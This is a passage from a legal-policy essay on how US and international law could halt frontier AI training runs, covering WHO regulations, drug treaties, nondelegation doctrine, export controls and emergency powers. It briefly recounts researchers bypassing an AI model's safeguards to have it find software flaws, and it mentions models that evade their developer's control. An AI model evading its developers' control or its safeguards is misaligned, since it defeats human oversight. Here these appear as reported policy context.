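The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The amended Regulations still define temporary recommendations as non-binding, and negotiators dropped proposals to delete that word. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) is therefore wrong to claim that the amendments would let the WHO "order global lockdowns". A year before the rejection, the State Department had praised the amendments for "maintaining full respect for sovereignty", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*.

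RISE Health's *Regulatory roundup* reported that the United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026. Leaving may not have ended its duties under the Regulations. HHS had warned that the amendments would become binding "regardless of the United States' withdrawal" unless the government rejected them.

The Ebola declaration came about four months after the withdrawal. With it, the WHO advised that "No country should close its borders". The next day the CDC barred most foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, although South Sudan had no confirmed cases. CDC's *Notice of Order Under Sections 362 and 365* (2026) bases the ban on the agency's own findings about the danger to the United States and does not cite the WHO declaration. The CDC was still renewing the ban in October (CDC's *Order* (2026)). In late November, with more than 12,000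 cases and 5,900 deaths reported in Congo, Tedros kept the emergency in force and again advised against unnecessary interference with flights (Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026)).

### What happens to the clause after a state leaves

A domestic clause that refers to an international body normally remains in force after the state leaves that body, until a domestic authority changes it. eCFR shows that the definition of a public health emergency in 42 CFR 70.1 still referred to the WHO in July 2026. The definition depends on a determination by the WHO Director-General, who can make one whether or not the United States is a member. On a plain reading, the Ebola declaration therefore met the definition. Ebola is also on the President's list, so the CDC could have relied on the declaration when quarantining an exposed traveller.

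This reading could be challenged because Tedros acted under the amended Article 12, which the United States had rejected, and the American regulation doesn't specify which version of the article it means. The difference hardly matters here, because the old version gave him the same power. It could matter a great deal if the parties to a halt treaty lowered the threshold for a finding and one of them had rejected the change or already left. Congress avoided that uncertainty for methyl bromide by tying American law to the ozone treaty as it stood on a particular date.

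The American government lost little by leaving the WHO clause in place, because the CDC can ignore a declaration and the health department can repeal the regulation. A statute that imposed a duty to act would be harder to escape. President Donald Trump started the withdrawal from the WHO by executive order, but a president cannot repeal a statute that way. If a halt statute did not address withdrawal, an American agency might have to keep enforcing the findings of a body in which the United States no longer had a vote. If the statute instead lapsed on withdrawal, the President could end the duty by leaving the treaty, perhaps during a halt. Congress could avoid both results by keeping existing halt orders in force after withdrawal until an American agency had reviewed them.

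### A halt finding that only recommends

Under a recommendatory system, the halt order would depend entirely on powers that national officials already had. If a government took as long to act as Germany did in 2020, a developer with two months of training left would have less than a week left when the order arrived. Germany delayed partly because it had few cases in January, but it also lacked some of the legal power to act. An AI statute could avoid that legal gap by letting an official issue a halt order as soon as the international body makes its finding.

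The finding should be enough to make that power available, but it should not be required. The WHO hesitated for a week in January 2020, which shows why a national authority may need to act first. An American rule on medical examinations for immigrants offers a model. According to CDC's *Medical Examination of Aliens*, since 2008 the rule has covered diseases that "meet the criteria" of an international emergency requiring notification to the WHO. It uses the international test without requiring a declaration. A halt statute could likewise let a national agency apply the treaty's test for dangerous capabilities itself, and the agency could keep doing so if the country left the treaty.

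The WHO's experience may still make a non-binding halt look more promising than it is. Governments that ignored its travel advice usually restricted travel more than it advised, because closing a border reassures voters at home while much of the harm falls on other countries. With a halt, governments would be tempted to do too little, because the developer's own country would bear most of the burden while the whole world shared the benefit. A treaty could require any government that declined to act on a finding to publish its reasons within 48 hours. Article 43 similarly requires states to justify their travel restrictions to the WHO, but most governments with such restrictions in early 2020 had not even reported them.

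## How far may Congress let an international body trigger domestic law?

Congress can almost certainly let an international finding trigger domestic law if it writes the prohibition itself and has an American official apply the finding. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such a finding could bind a company without an official applying it. A developer challenging a law that allowed this would rely mainly on the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power without guiding its use.

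### The intelligible-principle test

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress "all legislative Powers", but Congress cannot foresee every detail, so it often leaves some to an agency. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed this if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The statute must make clear what policy the agency should pursue and where its power ends.

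Most statutes easily survive a nondelegation challenge. The D.C. Circuit noted in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) that the Supreme Court has struck down only two federal laws on this ground, both in 1935, because Congress had provided no standard. Since then, phrases as loose as "just and reasonable" have been enough. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

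In 2019 the test looked likely to become stricter. In *Gundy v. United States*, the Court voted five to three to uphold a sex-offender registration law that let the Attorney General decide whether people convicted before its enactment had to register. But Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, proposed a much stricter rule, and Justice Samuel Alito, who voted to uphold the law, was willing to revisit the test, as Clarke (2026) recounts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who took no part, seemed a possible fifth vote.

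That majority did not form in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Federal law makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, but sets neither a rate nor a cap. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices including Roberts and Kavanaugh, upheld the scheme because the payments had to be "sufficient" for purposes Congress had defined. She refused to require a numerical limit, noting that a $5 trillion cap would satisfy the challengers without restraining anyone. In June 2026 the Court declined to hear a challenge to the HFC statute, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. The challenger, Choice Refrigerants (2026), had asked the justices to reconsider the test.

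Under Kagan's reasoning, a halt statute could satisfy the Constitution with a standard based on dangerous capabilities, without a compute ceiling. She also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy than when they concern a narrow technical matter. Congress would therefore need to give less guidance for a power to stop one named run than for a power to stop all frontier training.

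The test may be looser still in foreign affairs. Kavanaugh wrote separately that the nondelegation doctrine plays "an even more limited role" there because the President has some independent powers. He cited early statutes that gave presidents wide discretion, including one from 1794 that let the President impose embargoes "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". In the Supreme Court's tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Thomas argued that the doctrine protects core private rights and does not limit delegations over foreign commerce (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Gorsuch replied that Article I contains no such distinction (Reason, 2026). Three justices concluded that a link to foreign affairs did not excuse the lack of clear authorization from Congress.

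A halt order would have a weak claim to special treatment under any of these views. It would stop an American company from using its own chips at home, which looks much more like a question of private rights than of foreign commerce. Kavanaugh's argument was also about the President, whereas a halt order would give part of the power to foreign officials.

### Fixed texts, future decisions and American officials

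If Congress copies a treaty rule into a statute, it delegates nothing to the treaty body. It did this with HFCs, and the D.C. Circuit held in *IGas* that the resulting Act "easily passes muster". Congress had set the national limits itself, so the company objected to EPA's freedom to divide allowances among producers.

The constitutional risk is greatest when a statute gives legal force in advance to decisions that an outside body has yet to make. Even here, the government would have some useful precedents:

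- In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court upheld a trade ban that revived only if Britain or France failed to stop interfering with American shipping.
- In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), it upheld inspection rules for tobacco markets that took effect only if two-thirds of the growers voting approved.
- In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), it upheld a statute that applies state criminal law on federal land, including offences that the state creates later.
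- In *United States v. Rioseco* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld a wildlife law that punishes Americans for trading in animals taken in breach of foreign law. It rejected the argument that Congress had given foreign governments lawmaking power.

A developer's lawyers could distinguish all of these cases. Americans elect their state legislatures, and the tobacco growers could only accept or reject rules already written in Washington. The lawyers would rely instead on *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), which struck down a statute that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that the companies were regulating their own competitors. Similarly, governments with their own AI companies would vote in a halt body on whether an American rival had to stop. The D.C. Circuit's doubts in *NRDC v. EPA*, which Opinio Juris described as pointing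 to an impermissible delegation, would also support the developer.

Most of this difficulty goes away if an American official must approve the outside decision. After *Carter Coal*, Congress let coal companies propose prices to a federal commission, and the Court upheld the new system in 1940. In *Consumers' Research*, a private non-profit calculated figures for the telecommunications fund, and the challengers complained that the agency rubber-stamped them. Kagan replied that outside advice is acceptable as long as it has no legal effect until the agency approves it, however readily the agency gives its "say-so." Those advisers were private, but the same reasoning should cover an international body, because the legal force would still come from the agency.

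A halt that took effect before American review would face an objection that a federal appeals court has raised in a case about horseracing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes how two appeals courts split over a private corporation that enforces horseracing rules. The Fifth Circuit found the corporation's enforcement power unconstitutional, partly because penalties take effect before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviews them. The Sixth Circuit thought the possibility of review was enough to reject a challenge to the whole statute. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September 2026.

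### How the drug treaties change criminal law

Congress has linked criminal law to international decisions since 1970. Under 21 U.S.C. 811(d)(1), part of the Controlled Substances Act, the Attorney General "shall" issue an order controlling a drug if treaties in force in October 1970 require the United States to control it. The main treaty is the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* of 1961, which requires governments to take the "legislative and administrative measures" needed to carry it out. A UN commission of 53 governments can add drugs to the convention's lists on the WHO's recommendation, even if the United States votes against it.

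The 1970 date limits only which treaties count, so the Attorney General must still control a drug that the commission adds next year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control required under international treaty* (1973) gives the same duty to the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The agency can choose whichever schedule best meets the obligation, without the scientific findings or hearings that the Act otherwise requires.

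The treaty can therefore change the result. In 2018 the health department advised that cannabidiol, the active ingredient in a new epilepsy medicine called Epidiolex, had too little potential for abuse to need control under the ordinary American criteria. The DEA still placed the drug in Schedule V, the least restrictive category, because it considered this necessary under the Single Convention. But in *NORML v. DEA* (1977), the D.C. Circuit held that the treaty sets only the minimum level of control, and that the agency must follow the normal procedure to impose stricter controls.

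The Supreme Court has never ruled on this provision. Pennington and Zorn (2023), in *The Controlled Substances Act*, argue that it goes too far in delegating power to an international body. The government would answer that Congress wrote the offences and penalties, and that nobody commits a new crime until the DEA issues an order. That answer is fairly strong, but it does not explain what the agency is deciding when the law leaves it no choice about whether to act.

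The duty also has no deadline. In March 2018 the UN commission added several variants of fentanyl to the list of controlled drugs, and the DEA didn't issue its order carrying out that decision until November. The delay did little harm because the DEA had already controlled the variants temporarily under a separate emergency power.

Congress gave itself more protection under a later drug treaty, the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances. Before the UN commission votes on a substance, the US health secretary makes a recommendation that binds the American delegate. After the vote, the secretary checks whether existing US controls satisfy the treaty. If new controls are necessary and the normal procedure would take too long, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order placing the substance in one of the two mildest schedules. A halt statute could likewise make an accountable official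 decide how the United States votes on a finding.

The Supreme Court considered the emergency power to schedule drugs in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Ordinary scheduling took six to twelve months, and drug makers used that time to sell compounds that differed only slightly from banned ones. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, charged with making a drug called Euphoria in a home laboratory, argued that this standard gave the Attorney General too much of Congress's power.

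The Court upheld the power unanimously. It left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance when a regulation creates criminal liability, because this statute was specific enough to meet even that stricter standard. The Attorney General had to consider the history and extent of abuse and the risk to public health, give thirty days' notice and take account of the health secretary's comments. At the time, an order could last no more than eighteen months. The statute barred direct challenges to a temporary order, but defendants could still contest its validity at trial, which Justice Thurgood Marshall thought was the least the Constitution required.

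Congress could give an official power over AI training in nearly the same words. It would have to change the thirty-day notice period, because that would use up half the remaining time in a training run with two months left. Since the Court counted the notice among the limits on the Attorney General, Congress should replace it with another limit, such as a much shorter maximum duration.

### The trade panels and their fallback

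The trade statute goes further than the drug law, because it makes American agencies obey panels on which foreigners may form a majority. When the United States imposes duties on unfairly priced or subsidised goods from Canada or Mexico, a party can ask a binational panel to review the decision in place of an American court. Each panel has five members from the two countries involved. If the panel sends the decision back, 19 U.S.C. 1516a(g) requires the agency to take action "not inconsistent with" the panel's ruling by the panel's deadline, and no court can review that action.

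In August 2004 a panel gave the US International Trade Commission ten days to reverse its finding that Canadian lumber threatened American producers. The commission complied in September but protested that the panel had exceeded its authority. An agency can therefore carry out an outside ruling quickly even when it strongly disagrees. In this case, however, the United States kept collecting the duties on other grounds, and the dispute lasted two more years.

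Congress included a fallback in case a court holds the agencies' duty to obey panel decisions unconstitutional. The President may then accept a panel's decision "as a whole", and the agency must follow it. In December 1988 President Ronald Reagan accepted all such decisions in advance, in case the fallback was ever needed. That kept the system dependable for Canada but weakened the claim that a president would judge each decision on its merits.

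Nobody has needed the substitute clause so far. The D.C. Circuit dismissed constitutional challenges in 1997 and 2006 on jurisdictional grounds, the second after the two governments had settled the lumber dispute. The panels are also easier to defend than a halt body would be, because they decide whether an American agency followed American trade law, while a halt body would apply the treaty's tests and its own scientific judgement.

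### Is international delegation really dangerous?

Julian Ku warned in *The Delegation of Federal Power to International Organizations* (2000) that giving international bodies direct authority in the United States bypasses the Constitution's checks on who makes and enforces law. Curtis Bradley shared much of this concern in *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003). He proposed presuming that an international body's decisions have no domestic force until Congress or another American authority acts on them.

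Edward Swaine took an intermediate position in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004). He accepted that the Constitution limits these delegations but argued that they also disperse federal power, which is one purpose of the Constitution's structure.

Others thought the danger was exaggerated. Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle found in *The Myth of International Delegation* (2008) that governments had delegated far less than the critics implied, and had usually kept ways to refuse or withdraw. Kristina Daugirdas's *International Delegations and Administrative Law* (2007) emphasised that an international decision often passes through American agencies, whose ordinary procedures then apply.

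Guzman and Landsidle seem right about most existing bodies, but a halt body could order a particular company to abandon work worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rarity of such powers elsewhere is not much reassurance. Bradley's solution is less of an obstacle than it may appear, because after *Medellín* a halt finding would need an act of Congress anyway, and a halt statute would be that act. The remaining dispute would be over how much of the decision Congress could leave to the body.

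### Who would answer for a halt?

Much of the concern is about accountability. In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh asked whom voters should blame for a bad decision by an agency the President does not control. The question is harder to answer for an international body, because American voters cannot remove its foreign officials.

The Appointments Clause raises a related objection. It requires the President, a court or a department head to appoint "Officers of the United States", with Senate approval for the most senior. The Congressional Research Service defines officers as people who hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority under American law. Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the horseracing corporation's directors must be appointed this way because Congress gave them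 government power. A developer could make the same argument about members of a halt body whose findings were directly binding. The government would reply that they hold office under a treaty and exercise international authority, but this reply is weaker if American law punishes anyone who disobeys them. The objection largely disappears if a properly appointed American official issues the halt order.

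That official would answer to the President. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court ruled against laws that protect the heads of independent executive agencies from dismissal (Somin 2026, *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*). A president who opposed a halt could therefore dismiss the official about to order it. This makes the arrangement more accountable to American voters but less dependable for other countries.

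Defenders of delegation also point out that Congress can repeal any statute, as its reversal on Rhodesian chrome showed. But a repeal needs both chambers and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot let one chamber alone cancel an executive decision. A developer with two months of training left could hardly expect a repeal in time, so the power to repeal protects better against a bad treaty than against a single bad finding.

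### The treaty power and the commerce power

Besides avoiding an improper delegation, Congress needs a constitutional power that covers the subject, and a treaty can supply one. After two federal courts held that a 1913 law protecting migratory birds exceeded Congress's powers, the United States made a bird treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld the new law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the laws necessary to implement it.

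*Bond v. United States* (2014) left that principle in place but showed that some justices doubted it. Carol Anne Bond, seeking revenge for her husband's affair, spread toxic chemicals on the other woman's car, door handle and mailbox, causing a minor thumb burn. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The majority avoided the constitutional question by holding that Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime. Scalia, Thomas and Alito would have ruled for Bond on constitutional grounds.

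Congress could probably enact a halt statute under its commerce power, without relying on the treaty power. It can regulate economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Court applied this power to marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. Training a frontier model involves interstate commerce much more clearly, since the developer buys chips from other states and countries and sells the model nationwide. Relying on the commerce power would also let Congress legislate before the United States ratified a treaty, and the statute would remain valid if the treaty ended.

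Neither power makes an excessive delegation constitutional. *Missouri v. Holland* allows Congress to regulate a subject that might otherwise belong to the states, but that does not mean Congress may let a treaty body write the rules. The Court confirmed in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override individual constitutional rights, so a developer would keep its right to due process.

### Three versions of a halt clause

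Congress could choose among three clauses:

- Automatic: "No person shall continue a training run named in a halt finding."
- Duty to act: "Within 24 hours of a halt finding, the Secretary of Commerce shall order the developer to suspend the run, unless the finding falls outside the criteria in this Act."
- Discretionary: "The Secretary may suspend a training run to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, and may rely on a halt finding in deciding whether to do so."

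The discretionary clause is the safest constitutionally. Its standard comes almost word for word from *Touby*, and an American official makes every decision that affects a company. It could legally take effect as fast as the others, because a willing Secretary could sign the order within an hour. But the Secretary could also refuse, or wait for weeks while the developer lobbied. Other governments would have little assurance that the United States would halt its own companies, and so less reason to halt theirs.

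The automatic clause gives other governments the strongest assurance and is designed to take effect soonest, but it is open to every objection in this area of law. A judge could suspend it while considering those objections, so it might take effect later than any of the other clauses.

The duty to act is the better compromise, and the drug statute is a working precedent for it. It adds up to a day's delay and carries a moderate legal risk. The exception for findings outside the Act's criteria matters because, without it, a developer would argue that an official who must sign every finding has no "say-so". Checking that the body has made the kind of finding Congress described, about the right run, gives the Secretary a real but limited decision. Other governments would have to accept that the Secretary might occasionally refuse.

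If Congress still preferred the automatic clause, it should back it up with the duty to act, as it did for the trade panels. In *IGas*, the D.C. Circuit concluded that the ban on producing HFCs without allowances could not survive without the power to allocate them. A court that struck down an automatic halt clause might likewise strike down the penalties and inspection powers that depended on it, unless Congress had provided another way to trigger them.

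## Which existing laws could stop a training run today?

No law in the United States or the EU clearly lets an official stop a training run because the model is becoming dangerous. Britain has an emergency statute that might, and China's security laws are so broad that a developer there could hardly refuse an order to stop. The best evidence of what a government can do with existing powers comes from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to two AI models, and their developer switched them off for everyone.

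### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

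At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that it now needs an export licence for a stated item or transaction. Anthropic could no longer let any foreign national in any country use either model without a licence. The ban covered its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. It complied under protest, arguing that other public models could find the same flaws.

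On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for Fable or Mythos. Access returned the next day.

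The Commerce Department took a product away from users worldwide within hours, without a hearing or public comment, and Anthropic obeyed even though it thought the order was mistaken. But the order restricted access and did not forbid training. During the eighteen days it was in force, Anthropic could lawfully have trained either model further or started a larger one. A developer 60% of the way through a training run would have lost some researchers for two weeks but kept all its chips.

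The government also got a developer to restrict a model without ordering it to. In the same month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Officials could similarly ask a developer to pause training, but the developer could resume whenever it liked.

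### Was access an export?

The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security, if necessary by notifying a single company. A Commerce regulation also covers exports that might reach military-intelligence agencies in listed countries, including China and Russia.

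Neither section 4817 nor the regulation was a good fit. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021) applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process with a public comment period, and Fable had been public for three days. The department asked for comments on AI in 2018, but only as a broad category. The regulation is tied to particular countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. The department has regularly used is-informed letters to block chip sales to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

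The main dispute was over whether using a model online is an export. The Act defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with cloud computing, which the department has treated as a service outside its rules. Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support that view. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

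The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access to a model might copy the technology through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. That would make using a model harder to distinguish from receiving it. In response, the Harvard essay compares models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

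*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the narrower theory that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That might justify blocking those answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

The critics are probably right about access, but Rozenshtein calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export law. An is-informed letter could therefore take effect within hours and keep a halted developer's saved model in the country, without any change to the export list.

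No court has ruled on the dispute. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and had staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion said that losing Fable was making its business less viable. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Legion might have tried to continue, since the European airlines in the DC-10 case won a ruling after their ban had ended, but a customer whose access has been restored has little reason to pay for a test case.

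### What export law can reach at home

The Export Control Reform Act mostly deals with transfers, but it also covers what Americans do, "wherever located". The President must control their activities relating to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons and a few other subjects. Section 4813 extends this to activities that "may support the design, development, production" of such weapons, and lets the Commerce Department notify a person individually that an activity needs a licence.

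American export law comes closest to giving the government power over training. If tests showed that a partly trained model could already give expert help with a biological weapon, the Commerce Department could send the developer an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for further training. It would then have to refuse the licence if the training would make a "material contribution" to such a weapon. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to twenty years in prison.

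The weakness of this theory is that Congress seems to have had in mind people who help a weapons programme, and a developer training a general-purpose model may have no contact with one. The provision would also miss several dangers that a halt finding might identify, such as a model that evades its developer's control, because such a model is not a missile or a biological weapon.

Even so, a developer might struggle to challenge the letter. The Act exempts export-control decisions from the general statute that companies use to sue federal agencies. The developer would have to show that the department had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, and plaintiffs rarely prove the second.

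An international halt finding would help the government a little. One stated purpose of the Act is to carry out "obligations and commitments under international agreements and arrangements", wording loose enough to include a non-binding finding. But this purpose does not add AI training to the list of activities the Act covers.

### Emergency economic powers

IEEPA, the 1977 emergency-powers statute behind most American sanctions, gives the President wider powers over a narrower range of targets. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

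An American company training on its own chips in Texas fits neither of IEEPA's conditions well. The danger would come from a model made in the United States, although the government could point to foreign agents who might steal it. The government might also find some foreign interest in the property, such as a foreign bank's security interest in the chips. Courts have read "any interest" generously, but mostly in cases where the foreign party was itself the threat. A president could much more easily use IEEPA against a developer owned by a foreign adversary.

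IEEPA also exempts "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, to block President Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok, because users share information through it. Legion argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials too.

The export statute incorporates IEEPA's exemption for information, although the Harvard essay treats it as a limit that the export rules lack. Under section 4813, the Commerce Department may not control any item that IEEPA exempts, and section 4817, which the Anthropic letter cited, repeats the restriction for emerging technologies. Legion's argument therefore also applied to the department's main authority. It is uncertain whether the argument would have succeeded, because a model can write and run an attack program as well as describe one. The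 exemption protects imports and exports of information, which a training run in Texas need not involve, so it would matter to a halt mainly if the government tried to stop a developer from publishing its weights.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only one of these three statutes that clearly covers factories and equipment inside the United States. It allows the President to make companies fill government orders before others, and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. If the Pentagon needed computing power, it could require a cloud company to run the Pentagon's jobs first, and a private training run on the same chips would have to wait.

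The federal government has used similar wartime authority over materials to close an industry before. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to shut because it wanted their workers and equipment to go to metals the war effort required. In a halt, however, the government would want the chips to stand idle, and a judge might not accept that leaving equipment unused "allocates" it. A government that took over the chips for safety research would have a better case, if it really needed them.

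In 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act's provisions on industrial information to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. That requirement ended when President Donald Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models without certain restrictions. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, but the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the export-control statute has no expiry date.

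### How clearly must Congress speak?

All three statutes were written for other purposes, so a developer would invoke the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts will not read a general statute as granting a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorized it. In 2021, for example, the Supreme Court ended a national eviction ban that the CDC had imposed to slow COVID-19. The CDC had relied on a 1944 law that allows measures against the spread of disease and gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. The justices doubted that this law let the CDC regulate landlords and tenants nationwide.

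The Court's tariff decision of February 2026, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, applied similar caution to emergency powers. The government claimed that IEEPA's power to "regulate … importation" included the power to impose tariffs. The Court held, six to three, that it does not, at least in peacetime (Arnold & Porter, *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*, 2026). Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine (King, Farah and Clark, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, 2026). The other three thought ordinary interpretation of the text was enough.

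A halt order under IEEPA would be easier to defend than tariffs in one respect, because the statute expressly lets the President "prohibit" transactions but never mentions tariffs. The government would have more trouble showing a link to foreign property. The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine in the tariff case would probably want clear language about domestic industry, and the three who relied on the text would find none. The government would need two of those six, plus all three dissenters, who were more willing to give presidents room in foreign affairs. It would have to persuade all five that stopping a computation in Texas is a matter of foreign affairs because an international body asked for it.

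The scale of the order might matter too. Stopping one billion-dollar run is small compared with the policies the Court has struck down, such as cancelling about $430 billion in student loans. But judges usually consider the whole power an agency claims, and a power to halt any AI training would be enormous and new. The biological-weapons theory should fare better than the others because it has a built-in limit.

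Legion raised the doctrine in its complaint. Rasser concludes that if courts extend it to AI, only clear authorization from Congress will last. Bills pending in Congress would supply that authorization. A halt finding cannot replace it, because a finding can show that the danger is real, but the doctrine concerns who may act on that danger.

### Is training speech?

A halted developer would probably also raise a free-speech objection, and American courts would take it seriously. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer could build on that ruling by arguing that choosing what a model learns resembles editing. It would then call the halt a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts very rarely allow such orders.

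The government would reply that it is regulating conduct rather than speech. A model in training usually communicates with nobody outside the company, and the order would apply whatever opinions the finished model might express. Since *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card, courts have allowed restrictions on expressive conduct if they serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and go no further than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app affected speech, but unanimously upheld it on national security grounds. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so its speech claim was stronger than a developer's would be for a model no customer has used.

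The reply is strongest for a compute ceiling, which has nothing to do with content. It is weaker if the finding rests on what the model could tell people, such as how to make a nerve agent, because a judge might then apply the stricter test for restrictions based on content. The government could still win under that test. In 2010 the Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even when the advice was peaceful.

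Retaliation may be the more dangerous claim for the government, because the law bars officials from using an otherwise lawful power to punish a company for its views. A few months before the June order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the government used its models. Rozenshtein reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. The government could answer that suspicion much more easily if it had a finding from an outside body that applied published tests to every developer.

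Courts may never settle the speech question, because governments tend to withdraw controversial controls before a ruling. In a long dispute over files for 3D-printed guns, the government argued that constitutional claims had become moot once the State Department stopped regulating the files' export (*Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023).

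### What the states can do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Developers must report serious safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar reporting duties and a 72-hour deadline for incidents.

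Neither law lets an official order a developer to stop training. California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, including its training, and allowed the attorney general to seek injunctions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A state attorney general could still ask a judge to stop a run as a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that unreasonably endanger the community. Judges can act quickly in such cases, and an international finding would be useful evidence, though the developer would dispute whether it was admissible. The attorney general would have to convince the judge that serious harm was likely, and no court has applied public nuisance law to a model in training.

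### The EU AI Act

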